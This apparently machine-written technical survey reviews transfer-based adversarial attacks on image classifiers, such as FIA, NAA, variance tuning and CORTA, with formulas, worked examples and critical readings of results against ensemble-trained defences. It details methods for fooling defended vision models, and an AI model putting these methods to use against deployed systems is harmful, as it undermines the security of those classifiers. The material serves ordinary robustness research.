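Plain averaging comes within seven points of PGN and beats NCS on all four networks. NCS ranks below PGN here, which contradicts Qiu and colleagues, who reported that NCS outperformed the best existing attack with half the computation. NCS's smaller radius may explain part of its deficit. Zhang and colleagues used neighbours up to twice the budget away for NCS, and up to three times for PGN and AFA. The plain-averaging version presumably kept AFA's wider radius.

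AFA's advantage probably doesn't come from its measures of flatness. Zhang and colleagues found that their original formula could reverse the direction of the update after several steps, so they added the gradients from three extra points near each neighbour, which greatly improved the results. At their stated settings, the flatness terms have a weight of about 0.003 and change the relative weights of the four gradients by less than 0.2%. The final update is therefore almost exactly an equally weighted sum of the gradients at the neighbour and the three extra points.

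More sampling explains part of the difference between the attacks in the table, but probably not all of it. Wang and He found that extra random neighbours add little beyond 20, whereas two of AFA's three extra points, and PGN's one, lie downhill of another sample point. Gradients from points where the loss is lower may be particularly useful, which would be consistent with some version of the flatness argument. Testing this would require comparing downhill points with the same number of random points at the same radius.

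## How do feature-importance attacks choose which features to disturb?

Variance tuning and its successors raise a loss measured at the surrogate's output, while feature attacks target a layer partway through the network. Each layer of an image classifier produces feature maps, which are grids of numbers that show how strongly a learned pattern appears at each position in the picture. Each number is an activation, and each place in the grids is one feature. The final layers combine the features in a way that is specific to one network, but networks trained on the same photographs tend to learn some of the same features. Damaging those shared features on the surrogate may therefore damage them on the target too.

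A middle layer of the surrogate model has hundreds of thousands of features, and the attacker can't inspect the target model to see which of them it shares. The attacks below differ mainly in how they estimate this.

### Distorting features without ranking them

The earliest feature attacks hardly tried to guess. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) credits Wen Zhou and colleagues, in 2018, with first showing that an attack transfers better if it pushes a picture's intermediate features as far as possible from their clean values. In the same year Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2018), in *Task-generalizable Adversarial Attack based on Perceptual Metric*, proposed the neural representation distortion method (NRDM), which uses this distance as its whole objective. With $f_k(x)$ for the features of picture $x$ at layer $k$, NRDM maximises

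$$\|f_k(x^{adv}) - f_k(x)\|_2$$

NRDM uses neither the true label nor the classifier's loss, and its designers wanted perturbations that also worked against networks built for other tasks, such as finding objects in a scene. The distance is zero at the clean picture and its gradient gives no direction to move in, so NRDM first transforms the picture to create a difference it can enlarge. Naseer and colleagues attacked one middle layer of VGG-16, an older and simpler network. Attacking several layers at once took much more computation and barely raised the success rate.

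The feature disruptive attack (FDA), from Ganeshan and colleagues (2019), in *FDA*, distinguishes between features to lower and features to raise. It aims to weaken the activations that support the current prediction and to strengthen the rest, at every non-linearity in the network. To decide which are which, it compares each activation on the clean picture with the average of all the activations at the same position. Those above the average count as support. For one layer, FDA maximises

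$$\log\|f_k(x^{adv})\|_{\text{below average}} - \log\|f_k(x^{adv})\|_{\text{above average}}$$

However, a feature's activation strength is a poor guide to whether it supports the label, because a very active feature can be irrelevant to the label or even count against it. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks* that NRDM damages the features that oppose the true class along with those that support it, when an attacker should want the opposing features to grow. FDA does separate features into two groups, but it treats all features within each group as equally important.

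In their tests with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, NRDM succeeded on 61.3% of images against the undefended Inception-v4, while FDA (42.9%) barely improved on MI-FGSM (41.1%). Both feature attacks did worse than MI-FGSM against the three ensemble adversarially trained networks. On one of these, the success rates were 9.8% for NRDM, 8.9% for FDA and 16.0% for MI-FGSM. With a large ResNet as the surrogate, the three attacks performed about equally on the same defended networks. Moving the attack to the middle of the network was evidently not enough to overcome this defence.

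### How FIA weighs each feature

*Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, July 2021) gives each feature its own weight, starting from the gradient of the true class's logit, the network's raw score for that class before conversion to a probability. The attacker tries to weaken features with a positive gradient, because strengthening them would raise the true class's score, and to strengthen features with a negative gradient, because they count against the true class. The size of the gradient indicates how much the feature matters.

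A single gradient is a noisy measure of a feature's importance. Wang, Guo and colleagues plotted the gradients for a middle layer of VGG-16 and found large values scattered over parts of the picture away from the object. They attributed these to features peculiar to the surrogate, since a classifier learns any signal that improves its accuracy, including faint patterns that another network may never learn. To reduce the noise, they randomly damaged the picture many times, computed the gradient for each damaged copy, and kept what the gradients had in common.

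FIA works in four steps:

1. Make $N$ copies of the clean picture $x$ and multiply each by its own random mask $M_n$, a grid of ones and zeros that deletes each pixel with probability $p$.
2. Run each copy through the surrogate and compute $G_n$, the gradient of the true class's logit with respect to the features at layer $k$.
3. Add up the gradients and divide by the length of the sum to get the aggregate gradient: $\Delta = \sum_n G_n \,/\, \big\|\sum_n G_n\big\|_2$.
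4. Starting from the clean picture, use the momentum loop of MI-FGSM to minimise the weighted sum of the features, $L(x^{adv}) = \sum_j \Delta_j\, f_{k,j}(x^{adv})$, where $j$ runs over the features.

The last step subtracts the sign of the running total instead of adding it, because the attacker is now minimizing a quantity. The division in step 3 does not change the final image, because MI-FGSM rescales every gradient, so only the relative sizes of the weights matter.

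The sum separates consistent gradients from erratic ones. If a feature's gradient has the same sign under every mask, its total grows in proportion to the number of masks, $N$. If the gradient varies randomly around zero, its total typically grows only with $\sqrt{N}$. With the 30 masks that Wang, Guo and colleagues used, summing increases a consistent gradient about 5.5 times as much as a random one.

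If the attacker used the raw gradient at the clean picture as the weights, the weighted sum $L$ in step 4 would be a linear approximation to the true class's logit, and the first step would be the same as if the attacker lowered the logit directly. FIA instead averages the gradient over the masked copies and keeps that average fixed. After computing the weights, the attacker no longer uses the layers after $k$.

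### An example with three features

Suppose that the surrogate is looking at a photograph of a dog and that layer $k$ has only three features. One responds to fur and one to wheels, and the third responds to a fine speckle that happens to help this particular network. Real features seldom have such clear meanings. The attacker applies four masks and gets these gradients:

| Feature | Mask 1 | Mask 2 | Mask 3 | Mask 4 | Sum | FIA weight | Weight from mask 1 alone |
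|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| Speckle | 2.0 | −1.8 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| Wheel | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.5 | −2.0 | −0.49 | −0.22 |

Dividing the sums by their length, $\sqrt{3.6^2+0.2^2+2.0^2}\approx 4.12$, gives the FIA weights. The speckle feature has the largest gradient under every mask, but the gradient's sign keeps changing, so its sum is nearly zero. An attacker who used only the first mask would have put most of the effort into the speckle.

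The weights determine which features the attacker disturbs within a limited perturbation budget. Suppose one perturbation lowers the fur activation by 1 and raises the wheel activation by 1, while another lowers the speckle activation by 2. With the FIA weights, the fur-and-wheel change reduces the loss by 1.36 and the speckle change by only 0.10. With the weights from the first mask, the reductions are 0.62 and 1.78, so the attacker would choose the speckle change, which achieves nothing against a target network that has no speckle feature.

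FDA could strengthen a feature that supports the correct class. Suppose the activations for fur, speckle and wheel are 2, 6 and 1 on a clean picture of a dog. Their average is 3, so FDA would lower speckle and raise the other two, including fur, which is the best evidence for "dog". NRDM could change any of the three features in either direction, as long as the change was large.

### What the ablations establish

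Wang, Guo and colleagues tested the importance weights by running the attack with three objectives. The first maximised the total change in the features, much as NRDM does. The second weighted the changes by the raw gradient at the clean image, and the third by the aggregate gradient. The aggregate gradient beat both alternatives by a large margin on every target. Since the two weighted versions differ only in how they obtain the gradient, this is good evidence that averaging helps.

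This is weaker evidence for their explanation of why averaging over masked images helps. They argued that masks destroy fine detail but preserve shapes and general texture, so averaging keeps the object's features and cancels those specific to the surrogate. Their plots do show aggregate gradients concentrated on the object. But they did not report trying any other random change, such as the Gaussian noise that Wu and colleagues had used in 2018, so the benefit may come from averaging in general.

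The attack's success depends heavily on the probability of deleting each pixel. The best values were between 0.2 and 0.3 against undefended networks and about 0.1 against adversarially trained ones. At 0.5, the masks removed too much of the picture's structure, and success fell sharply on both. Wang, Guo and colleagues chose 0.3 for undefended targets and 0.1 for defended ones. An attacker who follows them must therefore know whether the target has a defence, which a transfer attacker may not know. Success was less sensitive to the number of masks and levelled off as the number approached 30.

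Against defended targets, FIA works better with copies closer to the original picture, whereas variance tuning worked better with a wider neighbourhood. However, the two methods operate at very different scales. If deleted pixels turn black, deleting a tenth of a mid-grey picture changes its pixel values by a root mean square of about 40 steps, compared with about 14 for the noise in VMI-FGSM. Even FIA's lightest masks therefore change the picture more than variance tuning normally does.

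The choice of layer also matters, and the attack transferred best from the middle layers of both Inception-v3 and VGG-16. Wang, Guo and colleagues explained that early layers assemble basic patterns and don't yet separate the classes, while late layers have adapted to the particular network. Zhang, Wu and colleagues found the same with their own attack on Inception-v3. Attacks on the deepest layers fooled Inception-v3 itself, the surrogate, most often but transferred less well, which is typical of overfitting.

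Choosing the best layer still takes some trial and error. Wang, Guo and colleagues shortlisted a few middle layers for each surrogate and picked one by its results. For VGG-16 they chose the same layer that NRDM uses, so the choice of layer cannot explain FIA's advantage over NRDM when VGG-16 is the surrogate.

### Weights from a path between a black picture and the photograph

Zhang, Wu and colleagues objected that gradients can miss important features because of saturation. For example, the score for "dog" might rise with the activation of a fur feature until the activation reaches 1, then stay level. In a photograph where the activation is 2, the gradient is zero because small changes in the activation don't affect the score, even though removing the feature entirely would make the score much lower.

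Their neuron attribution-based attack (NAA) avoids this by gradually brightening the picture from black to its normal appearance and adding up how much each feature contributes to the rise in the network's output $F$. In the fur example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the activation's rise and 0 over the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the activation's total change of 2 gives a contribution of 1, which is exactly what the fur added to the score. The contributions of all the features in a layer add up to the network's output if the output for a black picture is close to zero.

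Computing the contributions exactly would take nearly a million gradient operations for each point on the path, because the attacker would need to know how every single feature responds to the pixels. NAA therefore uses an approximation. For a feature $j$ and $n$ points along the path,

$$A_j \approx \big(f_{k,j}(x) - f_{k,j}(0)\big)\cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F}{\partial f_{k,j}}\Big(\frac{m}{n}x\Big)$$

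where $0$ is the black picture. The approximation replaces the average of a product with the product of two averages, which is correct only if a feature's growth and its influence on the output are uncorrelated along the path. If a feature grew only after the output had stopped depending on it, its true contribution would be zero, but the formula would still give it credit. Zhang, Wu and colleagues suggested that the assumption of independence actually improves transfer, because it stops the attack from depending on how the surrogate's early and late layers fit together. They did not compare the approximation with exact contributions.

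The NAA experiments also varied the balance between supporting and opposing features and tested five ways of transforming the contributions, from logarithms to exponentials. Equal balance and no transformation gave the best results. At those settings, the activations of the black picture are constants that drop out of the gradient, so NAA minimises a weighted sum of features just as FIA does. The main difference is that FIA computes its weights by averaging feature gradients over 30 masked copies of the clean picture, while NAA averages them over 30 copies of graded brightness, which resemble the darkened copies in the scale-invariant method.

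NAA's darkened copies keep every detail of the original image, yet they gave better weights than FIA's masked copies in Zhang, Wu and colleagues' tests. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, NAA beat FIA by 1.8 percentage points on Inception-v4 and by 14.4 points on one of the ensemble adversarially trained networks. So destroying fine detail can't be essential to finding features that transfer. The saturation argument also applies less to FIA than to a raw gradient, because FIA never uses the gradient at the intact image.

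*DANAA* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) replaces the straight path from a black image with a winding path that starts at the clean image. At each step, the double adversarial neuron attribution attack (DANAA) moves the image a small distance along the sign of its gradient, adds Gaussian noise, and records the feature gradients. It sums these gradients to get the weights. The paper reports an average improvement of 7.1% over NAA on adversarially trained networks.

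The DANAA paper attributes the improvement to a path that adapts to the attack, but its settings suggest another explanation. The gradient step size is 0.0025 and the standard deviation of the noise is 0.25. If both use the same pixel scale, the noise is a hundred times larger than the step, and the path is mostly a random scatter of points around the clean image, kept within the perturbation budget. DANAA would then be similar to variance tuning, which also averages gradients over random neighbours, except that DANAA averages feature gradients.

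### Better masks, and weights that keep up with the picture

The random patch attack (RPA) keeps FIA's loss and changes the masks. *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Random Patch* (2022) argues that deleting single pixels removes less detail than it seems to, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar. If each pixel is deleted independently with a probability of 0.3, the chance of losing all of a given three-by-three block is about 1 in 50,000, so almost every small detail remains partly visible in every copy. The scattered deletions also add pixel-level noise, which can interfere with the gradients.

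RPA divides the picture into square patches less than ten pixels wide, picks some at random, and multiplies them by random numbers between 0 and 1. A detail that fits inside a patch then fades as a whole, while larger shapes remain visible. The reported gains over the best earlier attacks averaged 2.9% on undefended networks, 4.7% on defended ones and 4.6% on vision transformers. *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varies the copies further with an attack called SAFER. It mixes blocks of the picture and also mixes its frequency spectrum, so that the weights cover abstract features as well as those with a recognisable meaning.

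A different weakness of FIA is that it computes the weights once, before the picture changes. As the attack proceeds, the activations move away from their clean values, and features that mattered at the start may matter less. He, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the Transferability via Feature-Momentum Adversarial Attack*, therefore proposed FMAA, which recomputes the weights at every step and accumulates them:

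$$\beta_{t+1} = \lambda\,\beta_t + \frac{G(x_t)}{\|G(x_t)\|_1}$$

Here $\beta_t$ holds the weights and $G(x_t)$ is the feature gradient averaged over 30 masked copies of the current image. The formula is the momentum formula from MI-FGSM, which the attack applies to the weights as well as the pixels.

He, Li and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1.1, and found that anything from 1.0 to 1.5 worked well. At 1.1, the old weights grow at every step, so in a ten-step attack the gradient from the clean picture ends up counting 2.4 times as much as the latest one. Success was lower with $\lambda=0$, where the attack uses only the latest gradient. FMAA is motivated by the need for up-to-date weights, but its best version gives more influence to the old ones. The benefit probably comes at least as much from averaging over more pictures as from keeping the weights up to date.

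FMAA also takes more computation, about 310 gradients compared with FIA's 40 (30 for the weights and ten for the steps of the attack). With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, He, Li and colleagues measured an average gain over FIA of 9.1 percentage points on undefended networks and 6.7 on adversarially trained ones. They did not test whether FIA would improve with the same amount of computation, although FIA's ablation suggests that simply adding masks would not help much.

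The blackbox feature-driven attack (BFA) also measures its weights on images already under attack, but it takes them from the intermediate steps of an attack called I-FGM. According to a 2026 benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, BFA is meant to suppress features specific to the surrogate and emphasise those that other networks share. Images partway through an attack on the surrogate may already have lost some of the features that only the surrogate relied on, so whatever still supports the true class is more likely to be shared by other networks. BFA also changes FIA's loss to treat supporting and opposing features differently.

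### More than one step in feature space

With a fixed weighted sum, the gradient of $L$ with respect to the features is $\Delta$ at every step, regardless of how the attacker chose the weights or how the image has changed. The attacker takes ten steps in pixel space but tries to push the features in the same direction each time. *Pixel2Feature Attack (P2FA)* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) showed that such attacks are essentially equivalent to a single step in feature space along the direction of importance. They therefore have the same weakness in feature space that FGSM has in pixel space.

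P2FA changes the features directly several times, guided each time by the importance weights, and then searches for a change to the pixels that would produce those features. The argument about single steps applies most clearly to FIA, RPA and NAA, which fix their weights in advance. It applies less strongly to FMAA, whose direction can change as the weights accumulate.

*Consensus-Robust Transfer Attacks via Parameter and Representation Perturbations* (Li, Li and colleagues, late 2025) introduces CORTA, an attack that treats the target as an unknown member of a family of networks close to the surrogate. Instead of ranking features, CORTA searches for a perturbation that works on the whole family. It represents the family in two ways.

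Other networks draw the boundaries between classes in slightly different places, which CORTA models as small changes to the surrogate's weights. It penalizes how strongly the output scores depend on the weights, rather than testing many altered networks. A perturbation with a low penalty should keep working if the weights shift a little. Other networks also respond to the same perturbation with different features, so CORTA randomly blends the activations of the perturbed image with those of the clean one and averages over many blends. The perturbation must then succeed even when part of its effect on the features is removed.

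Using one surrogate, Li and colleagues reported a success rate 19.1 percentage points above the best earlier method. FIA relies on a prediction of which features the target shares with the surrogate, and CORTA is designed to allow for errors in that prediction.

### Aggregate gradients in targeted attacks

FIA's weights have also proved useful in targeted attacks, in which the target network must give one particular wrong label. These are much harder to transfer. An existing method, feature-space fine-tuning (FFT), begins with a picture from an ordinary targeted attack and improves it over a few extra steps. It uses two aggregate gradients:

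$$\Delta^{combined} = \Delta^{target} - 0.2\,\Delta^{original}$$

$\Delta^{target}$ measures which features of the altered image support the target label, and $\Delta^{original}$ which features of the clean image support the true label. The attack then maximises the weighted sum of the features to strengthen support for the target label and weaken support for the true one.

In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2024) found that the picture tends to circle the edge of a flat region during fine-tuning. They therefore averaged the pictures from successive steps, giving recent ones more weight, to bring the result closer to the middle. They also replaced the pixel masks with patch masks and smoothed the aggregate gradients, reasoning that the parts of a picture that matter to a classifier usually lie close together.

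A plain targeted attack computed on DenseNet-121 succeeded against VGG-16 on 11.3% of pictures. FFT raised this to 34.8%, and the full method of Zeng and colleagues raised it to 50.3%. The attacks used fairly similar amounts of computation, since the plain attack ran for 200 steps and the others ran for 160 steps plus a short fine-tuning stage. Transfer to less similar networks remained poor. From ResNet-50 to Inception-v3, the same three attacks succeeded on 3.9%, 9.0% and 13.6% of pictures.

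### Two places to average

Variance tuning and FIA are both based on the idea that a single gradient from the surrogate is too specific to that model, so both average several gradients. They differ in which gradients they average and when in the attack they do it.

| | VMI-FGSM | FIA |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients averaged | Loss with respect to pixels | True class's logit with respect to middle-layer features |
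| Sample points | 20 noisy neighbours of the current picture | 30 masked copies of the clean picture |
| Frequency | At every step | Once, before the first step |
| Gradients in a ten-step attack | 210 | 40 |

FIA saves more computation than the last row shows. The 30 gradients for its weights go back only to the middle layer, and the ten steps that follow use only the layers up to that layer.

The chain rule makes the relationship between the two techniques more precise. The gradient of the true class's logit $l$ with respect to the pixels is a product of two factors:

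$$\nabla_x\, l(x) = \left(\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial l}{\partial f_k}$$

The left factor describes how the features respond to the pixels and depends on the early layers, while the right factor describes how the score responds to the features and depends on the late layers. FIA replaces the right factor with an average taken around the clean picture and computes the left factor at the current picture. Variance tuning averages the whole product around the current picture, with the loss in place of the logit. FIA therefore smooths only the late layers, and its average becomes less relevant as the attack moves the picture away from the clean one. Variance tuning smooths every layer and its average is only one step out of date, but it has to sample again at each step.

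The chain rule can't tell us which approach transfers better, and experimental results conflict. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, He, Li and colleagues found that FIA beat variance tuning on all eight of the other undefended networks, by 10 to 21 percentage points. In Wang, Ge and colleagues' benchmark, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, VMI-FGSM had a higher average than FIA.

An attacker can combine the two methods because, as Wang, Ge and colleagues note, variance tuning can correct the gradient in any gradient-based attack, and FIA is one. The attacker first computes the weights $\Delta$ from the masked copies and then replaces the loss in the variance-tuning correction with FIA's weighted sum $L$. The combined attack needs about 240 gradients, only slightly more than variance tuning alone. Since the weights are fixed, the noisy neighbours smooth the gradient through the early layers,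 which FIA does not smooth, while the masks have already smoothed it through the late layers. This suggests that the two gains could add up, but neither 2021 paper tested the combination. Wang and He's variance-tuning paper was published four months before FIA appeared. Wang, Guo and colleagues combined FIA with DIM, TIM and a method that spreads the perturbation over neighbouring pixels, but neither combined it with variance tuning nor used variance tuning as a baseline.

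## What did the two original papers find against defended models?

Wang and He ran nearly the same experiment as Wang, Guo and colleagues, though neither team tested the other's method. Each team attacked 1,000 ImageNet pictures with a perturbation budget of 16/255, in ten steps of 1.6/255, and reported the share of these that each target model misclassified. Both used undefended Inception and ResNet networks as surrogates, and Wang, Guo and colleagues also used the older VGG-16.

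Three defended targets appear in both papers. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) trained and released them with the paper that introduced the defence, *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. The three differ in design and in the fixed networks whose perturbations they trained on:

| Target | Design | Fixed networks it trained against |
|---|---|---|
| Inc-v3ens3 | Inception-v3 | Inception-v3, ResNet-50 |
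| Inc-v3ens4 | Inception-v3 | Inception-v3, ResNet-50, Inception-ResNet-v2 |
| IncRes-v2ens | Inception-ResNet-v2 | Inception-v3, Inception-ResNet-v2 |

All the training perturbations came from a single-step attack. Tramèr and colleagues proved that a network that resists the attacks it was trained on has bounded error on a future transfer attack, provided that attack is not "much stronger" on average. The 2021 papers in effect tested what happens when the new attack is much stronger.

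Errors on clean pictures probably explain little of FIA's results, just as they explain little of Wang and He's. Wang, Guo and colleagues used pictures from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and defences, whose organisers deliberately chose pictures that were easy to classify. IncRes-v2ens classified 97.9% of the competition's clean test pictures correctly.

### Variance tuning as the baseline gets stronger

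Wang and He added variance tuning to progressively stronger attacks. The table covers one target, Inc-v3ens3. CTM combines the resizing, shifting and scaling described earlier. The four surrogates are Inception-v3, Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and ResNet-101.

| Attack on Inc-v3ens3 | MI-FGSM | VMI-FGSM | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 as surrogate | 13.1% | 32.8% | 19.7 |
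| Four surrogates | 39.4% | 67.6% | 28.2 |
| Inception-v3 with CTM | 64.1% | 78.6% | 14.5 |
| Four surrogates with CTM | 91.3% | 93.6% | 2.3 |

The shrinking gain is largely a ceiling effect. In the last row, the attack without variance tuning failed on only 8.7% of the images, and variance tuning reduced those failures by about a quarter. The reduction was roughly the same in the first row, where failures fell from 86.9% to 67.2% of the images. In the two middle rows, variance tuning removed 40% to 46% of the failures.

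However, some of the drop in variance tuning's gain seems to come from overlap between the methods, which is hardest to see with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. With each of the other three surrogates, variance tuning added 21 to 25 points to plain MI-FGSM but only 4 to 6 points once the attack included CTM. The baselines with CTM were between 72% and 78%, so there was still room for a larger gain.

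In the table, CTM helps most against Inc-v3ens3. Starting from 13.1%, it adds 51 points, while three more surrogates add 26 and variance tuning adds about 20. CTM needs five gradients per step, compared with 21 for variance tuning. Existing input transformations could therefore achieve most of the success against this target.

IncRes-v2ens was the most resistant of the three networks. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, variance tuning raised the attack success rate against it from 6.2% to 17.5% without CTM and from 45.2% to 64.7% with CTM. With four surrogates and CTM, variance tuning raised the rate from 86.8% to 91.0%.

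### Nine defences that are not nine separate tests

Wang and He then attacked nine further defences, using CTM throughout. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, variance tuning raised the average success rate of MI-FGSM from 56.5% to 69.6% and that of NI-FGSM from 52.8% to 70.0%. With four surrogates, the average rose from 85.1% to 88.9% for MI-FGSM and from 83.5% to 90.1% for NI-FGSM.

Two statements in the paper don't match these figures. The text gives the single-surrogate averages as 66.5% and 67.0%, but the nine results in the paper's table average 69.6% and 70.0%. The abstract says the final 90.1% improves on the best earlier attack "by 85.1%", but 85.1% was that attack's own average, so the improvement was five percentage points.

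The individual results are more informative than the averages, particularly when compared with the results for the same classifiers with no defence in front of them. All the figures below are for attacks that use Inception-v3 and CTM. Feature distillation is a form of JPEG compression designed as a defence, ComDefend compresses the picture with a neural network, and NIPS-r3 is the defence that came third in the 2017 competition.

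| Defence | Classifier | MI-FGSM | VMI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | Inc-v3ens3 | 64.1% | 78.6% |
| JPEG | Inc-v3ens3 | 73.6% | 82.2% |
| Feature distillation | Inc-v3ens3 | 71.5% | 78.4% |
| ComDefend | Inc-v3ens3 | 80.1% | 86.0% |
| Bit reduction | Inc-v3ens3 | 45.9% | 59.1% |
| NRP | Inc-v3ens3 | 43.1% | 60.2% |
| None added | IncRes-v2ens | 45.2% | 64.7% |
| Random resizing and padding | IncRes-v2ens | 44.9% | 65.1% |
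| HGD | Its designers' model | 56.6% | 73.1% |
| NIPS-r3 | Its designers' model | 52.5% | 70.3% |
| Randomised smoothing | Its designers' model | 40.3% | 51.9% |

JPEG and ComDefend made Inc-v3ens3 easier to fool than it was on its own, and feature distillation did the same against MI-FGSM. Damage to clean images is unlikely to explain the JPEG result. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) found that JPEG lowered the clean accuracy of an undefended Inception-v3 only from 78.0% to 77.3%, whereas JPEG raised the attack success rate here by 9.5 points. Perhaps the blurring in TIM puts the perturbation into coarse patterns that compression preserves, while the compression removes fine detail that the classifier needs.

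Adding random resizing and padding to IncRes-v2ens made no real difference to attack success rates. For attacks that include DIM, which resizes and pads the picture in the same way, the rates with and without the defence are within half a point of each other. With four surrogates, VMI-FGSM succeeds 91.0% of the time in both cases. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports that the same combination came second of 107 teams in the competition, with a score of 0.924 compared with 0.773 for adversarial training alone.

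At least six of the nine defences therefore use two of the networks that Wang and He had already attacked. The average over all nine gives ensemble adversarial training much more weight than a reader would guess from the list of names.

VMI-FGSM with four surrogates succeeded on 77.0% of pictures even against randomised smoothing. This is consistent with the defence's mathematical guarantee, because changing every pixel value by 16/255 makes a perturbation far larger than the guarantee covers.

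### FIA depends heavily on its surrogate

Wang, Guo and colleagues attacked the three ensemble-trained networks and two others, Adv-Inc-v3 and Adv-IncRes-v2, which had been trained only on single-step perturbations generated against themselves. Ensemble adversarial training was meant to replace this weaker method. FIA beat MI-FGSM by 16 to 37 points in all 20 combinations of surrogate and target.

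The stronger comparison is with six earlier attacks, including MI-FGSM, DIM, TIM and PIM. PIM spreads each change over a patch of neighbouring pixels, and PITIDIM combines PIM with TIM and DIM. In the table, "best earlier" is the highest success rate among the six on that target.

| Surrogate | Attack | Inc-v3ens3 | Inc-v3ens4 | IncRes-v2ens | Adv-Inc-v3 | Adv-IncRes-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
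| Inception-v3 | Best earlier | 43.1% | 47.3% | 31.4% | 41.6% | 37.1% |
| | FIA | 43.9% | 42.0% | 23.5% | 54.5% | 54.9% |
| | FIA + PITIDIM | 62.5% | 63.2% | 50.9% | 64.8% | 59.0% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | Best earlier | 54.7% | 54.5% | 50.6% | 53.8% | 55.7% |
| | FIA | 46.9% | 44.7% | 37.4% | 54.9% | 56.8% |
| | FIA + PITIDIM | 54.9% | 56.2% | 50.6% | 55.1% | 52.9% |
| ResNet-152 | Best earlier | 58.6% | 64.8% | 47.9% | 54.3% | 54.6% |
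| | FIA | 61.4% | 60.3% | 41.7% | 70.1% | 66.7% |
| | FIA + PITIDIM | 69.6% | 72.7% | 61.4% | 66.3% | 62.5% |
| VGG-16 | Best earlier | 70.3% | 67.8% | 49.9% | 69.9% | 66.2% |
| | FIA | 85.6% | 86.0% | 70.8% | 87.8% | 86.3% |
| | FIA + PITIDIM | 77.3% | 80.1% | 67.0% | 74.7% | 71.4% |

On its own, FIA beat every earlier attack on Adv-Inc-v3 and Adv-IncRes-v2 with every surrogate. Its results were much weaker against models defended by ensemble adversarial training, where it lost to an earlier attack in seven of the twelve surrogate-target combinations, including all three with Inception-ResNet-v2 as the surrogate. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and IncRes-v2ens as the target, FIA succeeded on 23.5% of images, compared with 31.4% for PITIDIM.

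The paper's abstract reports an improvement of 12.8% against defended models. One can reproduce this number by taking the better of FIA and FIA + PITIDIM in each of the 20 combinations, subtracting the best of six earlier attacks, which is a demanding baseline, and averaging the differences. The same calculation for FIA alone gives 5.1 points, nearly all of it from VGG-16. With the other three surrogates, FIA's average advantage is only 0.6 points.

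Adding PITIDIM usually helped FIA, but with VGG-16 as the surrogate it lowered success on all five targets, by 4 to 15 points. TIM and PIM also did worse than plain MI-FGSM on every target when VGG-16 was the surrogate, so the drop is probably not due to a clash with FIA. On Inc-v3ens3, for instance, MI-FGSM succeeded on 64.3% of images, TIM on 55.1% and PIM on 50.2%. Methods that improve transfer from an Inception network can evidently reduce it from VGG-16, and a transfer attacker gets no feedback from the target that would reveal this.

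The choice of surrogate mattered more than the choice of attack. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, changing from MI-FGSM to FIA raised success on Inc-v3ens3 from 15.4% to 43.9%. Keeping MI-FGSM but switching the surrogate to VGG-16 raised it to 64.3%. The same switch also raised MI-FGSM's success on the undefended Inception-v4 from 41.6% to 81.1%, so Inc-v3ens3's training against Inception-v3 but not VGG-16 can explain at most part of the gain. Wang, Guo and colleagues suggested that complicated networks offer a larger search space, which makes it harder to avoid solutions specific to the surrogate.

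When FIA used two ResNets and two VGG networks together as source models, its success rate was 75.8% on IncRes-v2ens and between 88.0% and 90.9% on the other four targets, 6 to 10 points above the best earlier attack. These rates are only 2 to 5 points higher than with VGG-16 alone. The baseline figures may be unreliable, because the table gives identical results for PIM and PITIDIM on all five targets, which looks like a copying error.

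### What the attacker is assumed to know

FIA uses a mask probability of 0.1 for defended targets instead of 0.3, so the attacker has to know that a defence is present. This assumption is reasonable in itself. Athalye and Carlini (2018) argued in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* that any serious attacker would consider the possibility of a defence, and that an attacker without access to a model may still know which defence protects it. Wang, Guo and colleagues also gave PIM different settings for defended targets, so the earlier attacks had the same advantage.

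The way they chose 0.1 is a bigger problem. They varied the probability and measured success on four networks, including Adv-Inc-v3 and Inc-v3ens4, which are also two of the five defended targets in the results. A real transfer attacker might know that a target has a defence, but could learn which setting works best against it only by practising on similar defended networks. Wang and He's choice of neighbourhood size has the same weakness, although they used one compromise value for all targets.

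### Comparing the two papers

The two papers share some targets, so variance tuning and FIA can be roughly compared. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, VMI-FGSM scored 32.8% against Inc-v3ens3 and FIA scored 43.9%. Against IncRes-v2ens, they scored 17.5% and 23.5%. The papers used different images, but their MI-FGSM scores were within about three points of each other on each shared target, so FIA's lead is probably real for this surrogate.

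The order reverses when each method is combined with its input transformations. VMI-FGSM with CTM reached 78.6% on Inc-v3ens3, while FIA + PITIDIM reached 62.5%. Even MI-FGSM with CTM, Wang and He's baseline without variance tuning, reached 64.1%. CTM includes SIM, which averages over darkened copies, and Wang, Guo and colleagues did not use SIM in any baseline or combination. Their paper therefore does not show that FIA improved on the strongest transfer attack of its time.

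### How robust were the ensemble-trained networks?

A white-box attack uses the target model's own weights and gradients. If such attacks succeed on almost every image, then almost every image has a perturbation that fools the target, and a transfer attacker only has to find one without access to the target.

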